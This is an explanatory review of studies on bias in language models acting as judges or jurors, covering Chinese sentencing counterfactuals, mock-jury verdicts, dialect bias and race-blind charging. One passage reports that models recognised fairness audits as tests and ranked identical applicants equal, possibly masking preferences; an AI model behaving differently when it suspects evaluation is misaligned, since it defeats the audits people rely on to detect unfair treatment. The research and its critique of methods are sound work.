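The constant for each case, called a *fixed effect*, accounts for everything that the versions of the case have in common, such as the value of the stolen goods or the defendant's record. The coefficient α is the average remaining difference between versions. Because the formula uses logarithms, α is roughly a proportion, so 0.05 means sentences about 5% longer and −0.05 means sentences about 5% shorter. Without logarithms, a few very long sentences would dominate the result.

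Each factor has one reference value, such as male for gender or Han (the majority group) for ethnicity. The regression compares every other value of that factor with it. Of the 161 values, 65 are reference values, which leaves 96 comparisons.

Imbalanced inaccuracy uses the same regression with a different quantity on the left:

|predicted months − real months| = γ + α × (changed fact) + (constant for this case) + random error

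A model can be biased without imbalanced inaccuracy. In Hu and colleagues' example, which resembles Judge C in the scooter case, a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The real court gave both 150, so the model is off by 50 months for each group.

The two measures are harder to separate when a model is too harsh with everyone. If every prediction in the example were 100 months longer, men would get 200 months and women 300. The gap would still be 100 months, but the errors would be 50 and 150. Any group that gets extra months from such a model also gets a larger error, so the second regression largely repeats the first. This may help explain why models with more biased factors also have more factors with imbalanced inaccuracy.

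The real sentence also comes from only one version of each case. If a court gave a man 36 months, nobody knows what it would have given a woman for the same crime, but the measure treats 36 months as correct for both.

### How many biases would appear by chance

A result counts as significant at the 10% level if an effect at least that large would appear less than 10% of the time in a model with no bias. Across 96 comparisons, an unbiased model would produce an average of 9.6 significant results at the 10% level and 4.8 at the 5% level.

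The *Bernoulli test* asks whether a model has more significant results than luck would explain. For the 10% level, the probability of at least k significant results in an unbiased model is

P = the sum, for j from k to 96, of C(96, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁶⁻ʲ

where C(96, j) is the number of ways to choose j comparisons out of 96. DeepSeek R1-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model trained to reason before answering, had 25 significant comparisons spread over 22 factors. An unbiased model would reach 25 less than once in 100,000 attempts. LFM 40B, from the American company Liquid AI, had 12 biased factors. The test gives a probability of 25% for that result, so LFM 40B is the one model without significant overall bias.

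The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not. Suppose the version with a heterosexual judge happens to draw unusually long sentences. The versions with a homosexual judge and a bisexual judge will then both look lenient, because the regression compares both with that one reference. Chance results therefore come in clusters, and an unbiased model would get a high count more often than the formula implies. The other 14 models have between 19 and 39 biased factors, which is probably too many to explain this way, but their tiny probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. The pooled test of all 15 models needs even more caution, because the models come from only nine developers and many are closely related.

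The counts change little under other choices of method. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis without cases filed before 2014, when Chinese courts published judgments less systematically. In a separate check, they counted life and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate death sentences as 600. For GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the number of biased factors fell from 27 to 24 in both checks.

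### How often the sentence changes

These results are for temperature 0. The models appear in order of accuracy, measured by how far their sentences were from the real ones on average.

| Model (developer) | Inconsistency | Biased factors, out of 65 | Average error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B (DeepSeek) | 55.1% | 22 | 46 |
| Phi 4 (Microsoft) | 17.3% | 39 | 48 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 (Google) | 13.4% | 30 | 56 |
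| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B (Google) | 10.2% | 33 | 57 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 18.6% | 23 | 58 |
| Mistral NeMo (Mistral) | 11.9% | 25 | 59 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 14.2% | 27 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 17.4% | 26 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 14.0% | 30 | 62 |
| LFM 7B (Liquid AI) | 19.1% | 26 | 62 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 21.6% | 24 | 68 |
| Mistral Small 3 (Mistral) | 18.6% | 19 | 70 |
| GLM-4 Flash (Zhipu) | 7.5% | 26 | 73 |
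| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 11.5% | 25 | 80 |
| LFM 40B (Liquid AI) | 58.8% | 12 | 111 |

Hu and colleagues write that the average inconsistency is over 15%, then that around 18% of judgments lead to different outputs. The figures in their table average 20.6%, or 15.0% without R1-32B and LFM 40B. The median model changes its answer in 17.3% of cases.

Some of these changes may be noise rather than reactions to the irrelevant fact. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the answer to an unchanged file varied, though their pilot, which ran each query three times, could have supplied the figure. The wording itself may also matter. *LLMs in Court*, a study of two collections of legal tasks, found that minor variations in a prompt can materially affect a model's legal conclusions. A useful baseline would be how often the model's sentence changes when "The defendant is a man" replaces "Defendant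 is male".

### Which facts matter, and how much

Hu and colleagues conclude that demographic traits produce much more bias than other factors, and that procedural factors produce slightly more than substantive factors (the crime, the defendant and the victim). The latter difference is negligible, since 40% of tests on procedural factors across the 15 models found significant bias, compared with 39% for substantive factors.

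The appendix lists the sizes of the significant effects, but it omits two models and is incomplete for two more. The table below shows how many of the listed models gave longer or shorter sentences after each change, and the average size of the shift.

| Change in the file | Longer sentences | Shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is female, not male | 6 models (4–11%) | 3 models (3–4%) |
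| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han | 2 models (2–4%) | 6 models (6–13%) |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | 1 model (8%) | 8 models (2–12%) |
| Defendant is registered in another province, not locally | 2 models (1%) | 2 models (2%) |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | 6 models (3–12%) | 3 models (5–40%) |
| A high court hears the case, not a primary court | 11 models (2–10%) | none |
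| Defendant faced compulsory measures, such as detention, before trial | 8 models (2–10%) | 1 model (4%) |
| Trial was broadcast online | 5 models (2–9%) | none |
| Crime took place at 3 p.m., not 9 a.m. | none | 3 models (1–3%) |

For a three-year sentence, a shift of 3% is about one month and a shift of 13% is nearly five months. The 40% shift is from LFM 7B, which would cut the same sentence to about 21 months if the file described the judge as penniless. With around a thousand cases per factor, even a 1% shift can be statistically significant, so the number of biased factors reflects how many effects the test could detect, not their size.

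A small average change can still mean serious changes for some defendants. If a factor alters one sentence in ten and the average increase across all cases is 2%, the altered sentences are about 20% longer on average. Hu and colleagues report neither the typical size of a change nor how many defendants' sentences changed by a year or more.

The time of the crime works as an accidental control. There is no obvious prejudice about afternoon crime, yet three models gave slightly shorter sentences for it. Changing the season also shifted sentences by about 2%, up in one model and down in two others. Changes with no social meaning can therefore produce effects of up to 3%, whether through chance or sensitivity to wording. An effect of that size need not reflect prejudice when the changed fact is something like the defendant's place of registration. The effects of gender, ethnicity and wealth are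 larger, so they are harder to explain this way.

Court level and compulsory measures both have fairly large and consistent effects, but these effects may be the most defensible. Courts are more likely to detain suspects in serious cases, so detention, like a hearing in a high court, may be a sign of a more serious crime than the file describes.

### Women and migrants

Six of the nine models with a gender effect listed in Hu and colleagues' appendix gave women longer sentences. Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 made women's sentences 11% longer, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B made them 4% shorter. These results contradict Hu and colleagues' claim that, where gender affects the sentence, the models generally treat women more leniently, in line with earlier research on human decisions.

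The six models that were harsher to women were also more lenient to ethnic minorities, and the two effects are often similar in size within each model. GLM-4 was more lenient to women and harsher to ethnic minorities. The two values of each factor may have been accidentally swapped in the data for the six models, in which case correcting the error would make their results match GLM-4's in direction. This is a guess, and the effects could also be real, but it is worth checking before anyone cites the gender results in either direction.

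The claim about household registration, or *hukou*, is weaker still. Every Chinese citizen is registered in a particular place. Hu and colleagues cite research that courts punish people with rural registration more heavily, and they say the models tend to do the same. But their trigger sentences contrast local registration with registration in another province, and someone from another province may well come from a city. Among the models with significant effects, two are harsher to outsiders and two are more lenient, and none of these effects exceeds about 2%.

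### Do more accurate models have more bias?

Models with smaller average errors tend to have more biased factors (the correlation is −0.70). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns the courts' biases along with their sentencing patterns, so becoming more accurate makes it less fair.

The correlation depends heavily on two models. LFM 40B has by far the largest error and the fewest biased factors. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be chance in a sample of 14. Phi 4 has the second-smallest error and the most biased factors, and removing it as well leaves a correlation of only about −0.18. R1-32B, the most accurate model, has fewer biased factors than average. None of the models is very accurate, since even R1-32B missed the real sentences by nearly four years on average.

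Randomness is another possible explanation. Suppose two models both add 2% to sentences for a certain group, but one gives steady answers and the other erratic ones. If the difference between two versions of a case typically varies by about 20%, a test with 1,100 cases can detect an average shift of 1%. If it varies by about 80%, the shift must be around 4% to count as significant. The test would therefore find the bias only in the steady model. Erratic answers also tend to be further from the real sentence, so randomness could produce both large errors and low bias counts.

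The results in the appendix fit this explanation. The smallest significant effect is 1% in Gemini Flash 1.5, a steady model, and 2.8% in R1-32B, an erratic one. More than half of the significant effects in Gemini Flash 1.5 are smaller than 2.8%. R1-32B may therefore have just as many biases as the other models, with the weaker ones hidden by noise.

The temperature experiment also suggests that accurate prediction does not depend on the biases. When twelve models went from temperature 0 to temperature 1, the average number of biased factors detected fell by more than 40%, from 25.7 to 14.8, while the average error stayed almost the same, at about 65 months and then 64. Average inconsistency rose from 22.5% to 67.6%, however, and Hu and colleagues warn that the randomness may merely mask the biases. Raising the temperature would be a poor remedy in any case, because it would make each sentence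 more random.

Some biases could still come from court records. All 11 of the listed models that showed a significant effect gave longer sentences when a high court heard the case, and a model could easily have learned that association from real judgments. But judgments do not mention the judge's savings, so a model could not have learned from them to adjust a sentence to those savings. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some biases must have other origins. To test their explanation directly, researchers could measure the disparities between groups in the original judgments and check whether the more accurate models reproduce them.

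### Are the models too harsh?

The models' average percentage error of 219% proves only that some of their sentences were far too long, though Hu and colleagues read it as a sign of general harshness. Suppose a model is too lenient in nine cases out of ten, giving 30 months where the real sentence was 60, and too harsh in the tenth, giving ten years to a thief who really got six months. Its errors are 50% in each of the nine cases and 1,900% in the tenth, an average of 235%.

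The results on imbalanced inaccuracy are better evidence, and they suggest that the models' sentences tend to be too long. Qwen2.5 7B gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, and its average error was ten months larger for women. It gave minority defendants sentences about 10% shorter, and its average error was ten months smaller for them. Longer sentences increase the average error only if the predictions already tend to be too long, and the other large effects in the appendix follow the same pattern. However, Hu and colleagues label the column "Impact on Sentence Prediction", and if it records changes in the sentence rather than in the error, this argument fails. Reporting signed errors would show whether the predictions are usually too long.

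### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Hu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's fairness and its release date or country of origin. Size made no clear difference to bias either, though larger models tended to be less consistent. Qwen2.5 72B showed bias on 30 factors and the 7B version on 25, while Gemini Flash 1.5 showed bias on 30 and its smaller version on 33.

These comparisons could easily miss a real effect. There are only 15 models, all released between January 2024 and January 2025, and four are of undisclosed size. DeepSeek V3, by far the largest model of known size, ran only at temperature 1 and is missing from the main comparison. Most of the others are small or mid-sized. Only R1-32B was trained to reason at length, and every model had to answer without explanation. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, which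 can spend a long time reasoning about a case.

The test would be easy to repeat on those models because *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a toolkit that requires no programming. A user chooses a model, and the program sends it the JudiFair cases, runs the regressions and displays the three measures. The paper demonstrates the toolkit on GLM-4, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5, but its figures are identical to those of Hu and colleagues, so the demonstration is not an independent replication.

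Other recent counterfactual tests examine moral blame rather than criminal sentences. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tested four models on accounts of personal conflicts, swapping the gender of the narrator or of the other person. When changing the narrator's gender altered the verdict, the new verdict favoured the woman in 52% to 64% of cases, depending on the model and the comparison. For the other person's gender, the range was 69% to 84%. A share of 50% would mean no directional bias. A similar figure would be useful for JudiFair because it separates how often decisions change from whom the changes favour. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) also found that gender and pronouns affect moral judgments, using 27 variants of each of 550 sentences on six model families, including GPT and Grok. Neither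 result shows how the same models would decide a Chinese theft case, but both make it less likely that only the models in JudiFair are sensitive to gender.

Two other 2026 studies suggest better ways to run the test. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* uses adjustments to a model's internal activity, called steering vectors, that strengthen or weaken a concept. This lets researchers vary a trait without rewording the case. In one of the study's tasks, a criminal case, the only evidence is a statement the defendant made in one of two American dialects.

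*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) is about medicine, but its design addresses several of JudiFair's weaknesses. It presents each patient under eight combinations of race and sex and compares the answers with those for a white man. Both versions use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, which reduces noise. In one condition the file states the patient's race and sex outright, and in another only the name hints at them. The study covers 24 model configurations, including the same models with and without reasoning. A sentencing test built this way could show whether models treat a defendant differently when the trait isn't stated outright, and whether reasoning reduces any difference.

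## Conviction rates and the defendant's race in mock-jury experiments

JudiFair measured changes in prison terms, but jurors usually choose between two verdicts. Two experiments that asked models for verdicts found racial bias in opposite directions. In the newer one, models convicted White defendants more often than Black defendants. In the older one, the prompt never mentioned race, but models more often convicted people who wrote in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak.

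### One assault case, 2,304 verdicts

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeats an experiment that Fraser, Pica and Pozzulo published in 2023 with human mock jurors. The jurors read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial, with jury instructions, opening and closing statements, and testimony. The transcript has 24 versions, which cover every combination of the defendant's race (Black or White), the defendant's job (landscaper or dentist), the number of people making allegations (one or five), and the time between the event and the report (5, 20 or 35 years).

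GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, each judged every version 32 times, giving 768 responses per model and 2,304 in total. The queries were independent, and the models had no personas. In each query, the model first answered nine questions on matters such as the defendant's credibility, then estimated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict.

The models looked harsher than people in their estimates, which averaged 63.56, compared with 58.82 for the humans. But they looked much more lenient in their verdicts, voting guilty 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the humans.

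The two results are compatible, because a juror who thinks guilt is 64% likely still has a reasonable doubt. The human estimates also varied far more, so many more humans than models must have been nearly certain of guilt. If the estimates roughly followed a bell curve, humans convicted when they put the likelihood of guilt at about 60% or higher, and models at about 70% or higher. No one knows whether either threshold is too high or too low for this case, because the trial was invented and has no true verdict.

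The averages also hide a large difference between the models. The conviction rates below are approximate, worked out from the regression tables.

| Model | Average guilt estimate | Standard deviation | Guilty verdicts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 9.6 | 35% |
| o1 | 66.6 | 11.8 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 2.7 | under 1% |

Claude seems to have convicted about four times in 768 trials, always a White defendant with five accusers. GPT-4o convicted more often than o1, although its estimates of guilt were lower. Sun and colleagues report no significant difference between the models' verdicts (p = .277), but the chi-squared statistic printed beside that p-value, 453, would give a p-value of practically zero. The 21% conviction rate is therefore an average of three very different rates, and a different choice of models would have changed it.

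The questionnaire may also have affected the conviction rate. GPT-4o and Claude convicted in 26% of trials in a pilot that left out most of the extra questions for explaining verdicts, and in about 18% in the main study.

### Race, occupation and other accusers

Sun and colleagues report the effects on verdicts as *odds ratios*. The odds of conviction are the chance of conviction divided by the chance of acquittal, so a 20% conviction rate means odds of 0.25. The odds ratio for race was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.93). They read this as "1.58 times more likely", but an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of probabilities. The last column converts the odds ratios into approximate conviction rates.

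| Change in the transcript | Odds ratio | Approximate conviction rates |
|---|---|---|
| White defendant, not Black | 1.58 | 25% against 17% |
| Dentist, not landscaper | 1.25 | 23% against 19% |
| Five accusers, not one | 18.16 | 39% against 3% |
| Report after 5 years, not 35 | 1.60 | 25% against 17% |

Claude hardly ever convicted, so the racial gap is wider when only the other two models are counted, at about 37% against 26%. The effect of race on the 0–100 guilt scale is harder to judge because the statistics printed for it are identical to those for reporting delay, which looks like a copying error.

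The human jurors in the study by Fraser and colleagues, most of them White, were also harsher on the White defendant and on the defendant with five accusers. Unlike the models, they showed no robust reaction to occupation or delay.

Of these factors, only race and occupation are clearly extra-legal. Sun and colleagues call the models' response to multiple accusers a logical fallacy, but if five people independently make similar accusations, that is some evidence that each is telling the truth. Many courts exclude other allegations for fear that jurors will convict a person because of their character, but a juror who does hear them in court would be reasoning badly to ignore them. Delay is also relevant, since memories fade.

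Sun and colleagues also showed each model pairs of transcripts that differed in one factor and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. The 24 versions form 12 pairs that differ only in race. GPT-4o and o1 showed no racial bias in this test, and Claude mostly refused to choose.

In the other paired results, the figures labelled "p" appear to be the share of pairs in which the model picked a given defendant, not significance levels. Sun and colleagues interpret a value of 1.000 for multiple accusers as no bias in GPT-4o but as a strong tendency in o1. If the value is a share, both models picked the defendant with five accusers every time.

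When comparing the defendants side by side, o1 always rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty than the dentist. Across the separate trials, however, the models were harsher on the dentist, and Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between models in that effect. The question format may have reversed the occupational bias.

### What the models' answers can explain

Sun and colleagues asked the nine questions to find out why race affected the outcome. They used *mediation analysis*, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. For example, changing the defendant's race might lower the credibility rating, and a lower rating might go with a higher estimate of guilt.

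Three of the models' answers seemed to account for part of the effect of the defendant's race. The models rated White defendants as slightly more typical sex offenders and slightly less credible, and their answers expressed slightly more shame at White defendants' behaviour. Sun and colleagues connect the shame answers with the Black Sheep Effect, people's tendency to judge wrongdoers from their own group more harshly. The three answers correlate only weakly with race, at about 0.07 to 0.12 in size, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

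Race had a much stronger link (0.43) with the models' reported worry about appearing racist, which was higher when the defendant was Black. Sun and colleagues reject this worry as an explanation because it did not significantly account for the effect when they tested it alone. But it did when they tested all the candidate explanations together, so overcorrection remains a possibility.

A shame rating is generated text, and it doesn't show that the model feels shame or that anything similar caused the verdict. The ratings may also influence the verdict because they come first. An LLM generates each word from the preceding text, including its own answers, so a model that has just rated the defendant as a typical offender may convict partly because a guilty verdict is consistent with that rating. The questionnaire would then have helped create the link between ratings and verdicts that it was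 meant to detect.

Mediation analysis can still suggest what to test next. Researchers could insert a randomly chosen credibility rating, ask for the verdict, and see whether the racial gap in convictions shrinks. They could also ask for the verdict before the credibility rating.

### Why 32 answers are not 32 jurors

Thirty-two answers from o1 to the same transcript are more like repeated answers from one biased juror than verdicts from 32 people with different histories. More answers would give a better estimate of o1's bias, but would not show how other models are biased.

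The experiment has 2,304 answers from three models, but they all concern one case, and a detail of that case could be responsible for the whole racial effect. The confidence interval for race therefore describes what would probably happen if the same three models judged the same transcript again, and doesn't cover other models or other crimes. A hundred different cases with a few runs each would be much more informative than one case with thousands of runs.

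The same problem affects the claim that models are more consistent than people. Human jurors' answers vary because individuals disagree, while a model's answers vary because of randomness that the researchers partly control. Sun and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the OpenAI models and 0.5 for Claude, which may partly explain why Claude varied least. They report that the models had less than a third of the human variability, but this clearly holds only for Claude. o1's standard deviation was 11.8, while the human figures ranged from 22 to 32 depending on the version.

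Repeated runs are still useful for measuring noise. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a medical test in which six models gave different decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs of identical runs. Sun and colleagues ran each version 32 times, so the same kind of variation can be measured in their experiment.

### When dialect is the only clue

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in different dialects without stating anyone's race. They adapted the *matched guise* method from linguistics, in which listeners judge the same message in different dialects. One tweet in their data begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its Standard American English counterpart begins "I am so happy". They used 2,019 such pairs, along with unpaired tweets in each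 dialect.

In one experiment, the prompt stated that the writer of a tweet was accused of an unspecified crime, and the tweet was the only evidence. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "convicted" and "acquitted". In another, the prompt stated that the writer had committed first-degree murder, and the options were life in prison and death.

| Outcome | African American English | Standard American English |
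|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The conviction gap appeared in every model that could do the test, and the death-sentence gap in all but T5. A tweet about bad dreams is no evidence of a crime, so every conviction was an error. The models convicted speakers of Standard American English in 62% of cases, which is as troubling as the gap between the dialects.

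These results are now mainly of historical interest. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. Ten had no training on human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. The models also chose between two words after reading a single tweet, which is very different from reading a trial transcript.

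Tests on newer models still find dialect bias, but they cover judgments about character, jobs or housing, not verdicts. The largest test, reported in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, short texts in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by about 30 percentage points on average.

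Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found a much smaller effect in ten open-weight models. They measured how likely each model was to describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate with words such as "shady" or "reliable". African American English made negative words more likely, but the shifts were only modestly larger than those from trivial changes, such as saying that a person likes red instead of blue.

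Some of the shifts also made little sense as stereotypes. In the roommate test, African American English made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely. A model may become less predictable when it reads a dialect that was rare in its training data. That explanation would be a weaker objection to Hofmann and colleagues' verdict results, because they compared two opposite outcomes. If the dialect had made both verdicts equally more likely, the preferred verdict would have stayed the same.

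### Why the results point in opposite directions

Törnberg's results make it less likely that newer models have simply reversed their bias, because the same 19 models favored names associated with Black Americans but penalized dialect. All 19 rated a person whose biography contained such a name as more hireable than someone with a White-sounding name, by an average of 3 percentage points. The penalty for dialect was about ten times as large.

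Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the most visible kinds of discrimination. Anyone can test whether a model prefers the name Emily to Lakisha, so developers have a reason to correct that bias, perhaps too strongly. Dialect bias is harder to audit and may escape correction. Hofmann and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had human-feedback training. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably, but its associations with their dialect were not significantly better.

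Haq and Saldías (2026) offer indirect support in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two open-weight models to complete sentences on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when users wrote in African American English. This suggests that safety training makes models respond to explicit labels, although the study tested how models respond to users, not defendants.

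Other evidence complicates this explanation. Names did not help Black people on every question in Törnberg's study, since 18 of the 19 models rated them as less self-disciplined. In the pain study, neither stated race nor names produced a difference that remained significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, although the bias should have shrunk if explicit labels always triggered a correction.

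The type of crime may matter as much as the cue. Sun and colleagues cite research finding that people associate sexual assault with White offenders, and their models rated the White defendant as a slightly more typical sex offender. Hofmann and colleagues used murder and an unspecified crime. If stereotypes about crimes drive the results, the racial gap in Sun and colleagues' experiment might shrink or reverse in a trial for street robbery.

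The amount of evidence also differs. Dialect might have a much smaller effect in a full trial, because eight pages of testimony give a model many reasons to convict or acquit, while a single tweet gives it little except the writer's style.

A better experiment would vary all these things together. Researchers could write versions of the same transcript that state or omit the defendant's race, with the testimony in either dialect, and repeat this for several crimes. They would also need to signal race in more than one way, because an audit that used only names could reach a different conclusion from one that used only labels. The pain study cites a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

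### One defendant at a time or side by side

The reversed occupation effect in o1 may mean that some apparent biases depend on the form of the question. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models distribute charitable aid, provides a clearer example. Models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared requests side by side.

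In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four.

The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants. This was about half the advantage in the charity test and did not meet the corrected threshold. The data are precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

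In this work, the effect that rivalled demographics was the applicant's position in the list, although the pain study describes the work as evidence that switching between rating and ranking can matter as much as demographics. The first applicant gained 0.11 of a place on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on rankings. The difference between those two effects is uncertain, so position may not matter more than race. Researchers running a paired jury test should still swap the order of the transcripts in half the runs.

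Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models ranked four applications equal every time when only the names differed. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. These ties don't prove that they were hiding a racial preference, because the models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. They may have judged that identical applications deserve the same rank. Either way, when GPT-4o and o1 show no racial bias between two otherwise identical transcripts, that is weak evidence of how they would treat two real defendants.

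To keep any single request from looking like an audit, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality. Across many requests, each racial group had strong and weak applications equally often. Jury researchers could do the same with cases that have strong and weak evidence.

Side-by-side comparison can also increase bias. Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate the content of matched tweets in two dialects for traits such as intelligence and rudeness, first separately and then in pairs. In DeepSeek-V3, the average gap in ratings between the dialects grew by about half when the tweets appeared together. The two tweets look different, unlike applications that differ only in a name, so the model has something to compare. Courts usually judge defendants one at a time, but co-defendants who speak different dialects could face this kind of comparison.

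### Hiding race from the decision-maker

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, deleting the defendant's race from the transcript would remove its effect, since the Black and White versions would be identical. Real case files contain many other clues to race, as California's experience with *race-blind charging* shows. The state requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race, or descriptions of skin colour.

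In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a program they built that uses GPT-4.1 to remove clues to race from police reports. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 reports, it removed everything the law requires from 96.7% of them. It also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and other clues that the law allows to remain.

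The researchers then estimated how well someone could still guess the arrested person's race. An LLM scored 1,445 reports for different kinds of clues, and a statistical model used the scores to predict whether the person was White. The figures below are the chance of correctly telling which of two reports from the same county is about a White person and which is about a non-White person. A figure of 0.5 is pure guessing.

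| Information available | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After the removals required by law | 0.702 |
| After removals by bc2 | 0.627 |
| Only basics such as the alleged offence and county demographics | 0.529 |

The legal requirement removes about 40% of the extra information in the full report, and bc2 removes about two thirds. These estimates assume that the program finds every clue it targets, so the real protection is somewhat weaker. A model judge may also be better than a prosecutor at combining the clues that remain. The pain study cites research in which nine open-weight models could detect applicants' identities from résumés even after identifying details were removed.

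Dialect is especially hard to hide. Walia and colleagues argue that a victim's words in African American English should usually stay in the report because prosecutors need the original evidence. Translating them could change their meaning. Abdullah and Orji cite a study in which official court transcribers misrecorded testimony in this dialect often enough to distort the legal record. But keeping the original words also keeps the dialect, which changed verdicts in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment.

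Removing only the race label could make outcomes worse for some defendants. If safety training makes a model more careful when it reads that a defendant is Black, deleting that fact might remove the protection and leave the dialect penalty in place. However, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often increased bias, which suggests the opposite. Researchers could settle the question for a given model by running the same testimony with and without the race label.

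Models may also rely on the remaining clues to race without good reason. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) gave four recent models a simulated triage task in which the researchers knew how much each piece of information should count. The models gave too much weight to details linked to a group that predicted nothing about the patient. When the same details became useful, the models adjusted too little. In a criminal case, a model that cannot see race might give too much weight to a neighbourhood or a previous address.

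Even if race were perfectly concealed, decision-makers could still guess it. Walia and colleagues warn that prosecutors who mostly handle cases from a disadvantaged group may assume that every anonymous suspect belongs to it, and so treat everyone equally but more harshly. The researchers have completed a randomised trial of how race-blind charging affects prosecutors' decisions, which should provide more direct evidence than the guessing test.

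## Sympathy, reputation and skilled argument as influences on model judges

A court can also go wrong by pitying one of the parties, deferring to a famous name or siding with the better lawyer. Some models were less swayed by sympathy than human judges were, which is the strongest evidence that a model judge could be fairer than a human one. The results on reputation are mixed, and those on skilled argument are more worrying.

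### Two cases that federal judges had already decided

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, had US federal judges spend 55 minutes on an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. Versions of the file differed in whether the lower court's decision agreed with an earlier ruling on the same legal point. They also differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on that point. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, but the judges responded to the character.

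Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of these judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried and failed to make the model act more like a human judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the model Claude drafted and they edited, they describe asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

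Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reuses an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran with 61 federal judges in *Law Matters* (2022). A court in Wyoming or South Dakota must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs a claim over a car accident. The accident happened in one of those two states, and both parties live in the other. Wyoming has a fixed rule that applies the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a flexible standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The file also makes either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

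GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, while the human judges did so 52% of the time. Random guessing between the two states would give 50%, but the judges may not have been guessing. One state capped damages, and Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. A judge who always did this would be right in half the versions. Klerman and Spamann also report that judges who should have applied the flexible standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. A judge who always followed that rule would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, and so would also score 50%.

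This second experiment found no sign that sympathy influenced the human judges, but with 61 judges spread over eight versions, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Other experiments did find that sympathy had an effect. In a study described on a legal blog hosted by Reason, judges were more likely to strike down a jail's strip-search policy when the plaintiff was a college student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew their ruling would apply to every inmate.

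*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. This matters to defendants because the length of a sentence from a human judge depends partly on which judge hears the case.

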